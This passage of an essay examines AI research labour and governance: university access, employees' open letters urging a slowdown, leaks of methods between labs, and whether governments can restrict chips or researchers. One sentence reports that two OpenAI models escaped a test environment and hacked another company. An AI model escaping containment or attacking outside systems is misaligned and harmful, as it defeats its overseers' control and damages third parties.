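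Other scientists also lose access to results. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities increasingly struggle to reproduce or challenge the private models on which much research now relies. They think universities should stop competing at the frontier and focus on judging and checking knowledge. That is a reasonable division of labour, but universities can't check much without the code, the data and enough chips to repeat an experiment.

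Frontier labs also train new graduates, who can practise on clusters that no university could afford and may later take that experience to a start-up or back to a university. The recent rise in new PhDs choosing academia also suggests that researchers don't move only towards industry, although some of those graduates may join companies after a year or two.

Collaboration may offset part of the loss too. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers with public code and found that purely academic teams still wrote most of them. Teams that mixed academics with company staff had more success with both their papers and their code. The collaboration may not have caused that success, since companies may choose to work with academic groups that are already strong. The mixed teams' questions and working habits also resembled those of companies, so universities may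 be giving up some independence in exchange for better results.

### A letter from the staff

A small workforce that is hard to replace ought to have power over its employers. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter about the automation of AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number soon passed 1,200. They warned that capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. They noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

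The letter looks more like an industry asking the government for help than like workers putting pressure on their bosses. The signatories did not ask anything of their employers, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Several of the employers signed it, including Amodei, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

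In another letter, which came closer to real pressure, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Anthropic had already refused. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*), so the employees were asking their companies to give up a possible deal.

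It is hard to say what the letter *Pacing the Frontier* changed. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed its aim (Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). But on the day it appeared, Altman suggested in a podcast that AI development might need pacing. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, which would have alarmed people without any letter. In September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the release of more powerful tools (Gibson (2026) describes the response in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He had signed the letter himself, so he might well have written the essay without it.

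Public signatures most plausibly affect what people in rival labs believe about each other. Suppose five labs would each slow down if the other four did, but none knows that the others feel the same. All five keep racing, although they would prefer to slow down together. Signatures from every lab make this misunderstanding less likely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing.

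The signatories share a worry but are still far from an agreement. The Decoder reports that one OpenAI researcher signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and a Google employee signed despite thinking deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

The signatories also made no threat, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023 and got their way within days. By the earlier estimate, about 1,250 resignations would halve frontier progress if the 80/20 rule held and the best researchers were the ones who left. The letter attracted nearly that many names. If the signatories were instead average members of a field of 10,000, their resignations would slow research by only about 6%.

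Brookings suggests more lasting ways to use such power, such as a staff representative on the board or a works council (a body of employees that management must consult). These would help only if staff wanted something different from management. Researchers whose wealth is mostly in company shares may not want to slow their company down. Shares can also keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let the company cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

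### Secrets and shared habits

Secrets are hard to keep when researchers move freely between labs. If 50 people know a valuable trick and each has a 10% chance of joining a rival this year, the chance that all of them stay is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only five people know it, the chance is 59%. A lab can protect its methods by telling fewer people, but then its researchers waste time rediscovering what a colleague already knows.

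Leaks make it harder for any one company to stay far ahead. People who fear one company having too much power may welcome this, and leaks also let the whole field build on good methods sooner. But a lab could spend six months on safety and remain in front if it led by two years, not if it led by three months. *Pacing the Frontier* expresses concern about this competitive pressure.

People who move between the same few labs may also come to share assumptions. Houssard cites research showing that AI papers with authors from companies increasingly concentrate on a few tasks and methods. If similar backgrounds led the eight labs in the earlier example to pursue only two approaches between them, the chance that at least one approach worked would drop from 83% to 36%.

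Researchers may concentrate on a few methods because those methods work. After the transformer was introduced in 2017, it made sense for most researchers to improve it instead of looking for a replacement. Unusual ideas can still get funding when someone as famous as LeCun or Silver proposes them. But a young researcher without their reputation may be more likely than they are to have an idea that the leading labs have overlooked.

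### Watching people or counting chips

A government that wanted to slow AI would do so most effectively by restricting whichever input is the binding constraint. In a field with researchers at 2, compute at 0.5, equal weights and σ at 0.5, halving compute cuts output by 44%, while halving researchers cuts it by only 17%. If the two levels were swapped, halving researchers would cut output by 44% and halving compute by 17%.

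The government must also be able to enforce the restriction, which is clearly easier with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny them to particular users, and that few companies make them. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, and reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A large data centre also needs as much electricity as a city, which makes it hard to hide.

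Counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A limit on chips also gets weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result halves each year, a limit that stops a dangerous model today would have to be 32 times tighter to stop it in five years. And if Byrnes is right that a consumer graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system, no practical limit on chips would help, leaving only the researchers to monitor.

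There are far fewer AI researchers than chips, but researchers are much harder to control. They can teach others what they know in conversations that nobody records. Governments already influence where researchers work, mainly through visas. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. But researchers whom one country turns away can keep working elsewhere, possibly in a competing country.

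Direct restrictions would raise serious civil-liberties problems. To prevent people from using or sharing what they know, a government would have to limit what they publish, whom they work for and perhaps where they travel. It would also have to monitor them for years, because people cannot give back knowledge. Suspicion would probably fall most heavily on foreigners. America's Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent unfairly.

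Nuclear weapons designers accept security clearances and limits on publication, as supporters of restrictions can point out, but they chose to join a secret government programme, and their knowledge has few other uses. The methods for building advanced AI are much the same as those researchers use to translate languages and search for new medicines, and thousands of people learned them before any such rules existed.

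Governments could instead treat researchers as a source of information. Legal protection for employees who report dangerous work would restrict nobody's movements or speech. It would also help with the main weakness of counting chips, because the people who run the experiments know what the chips are being used for.
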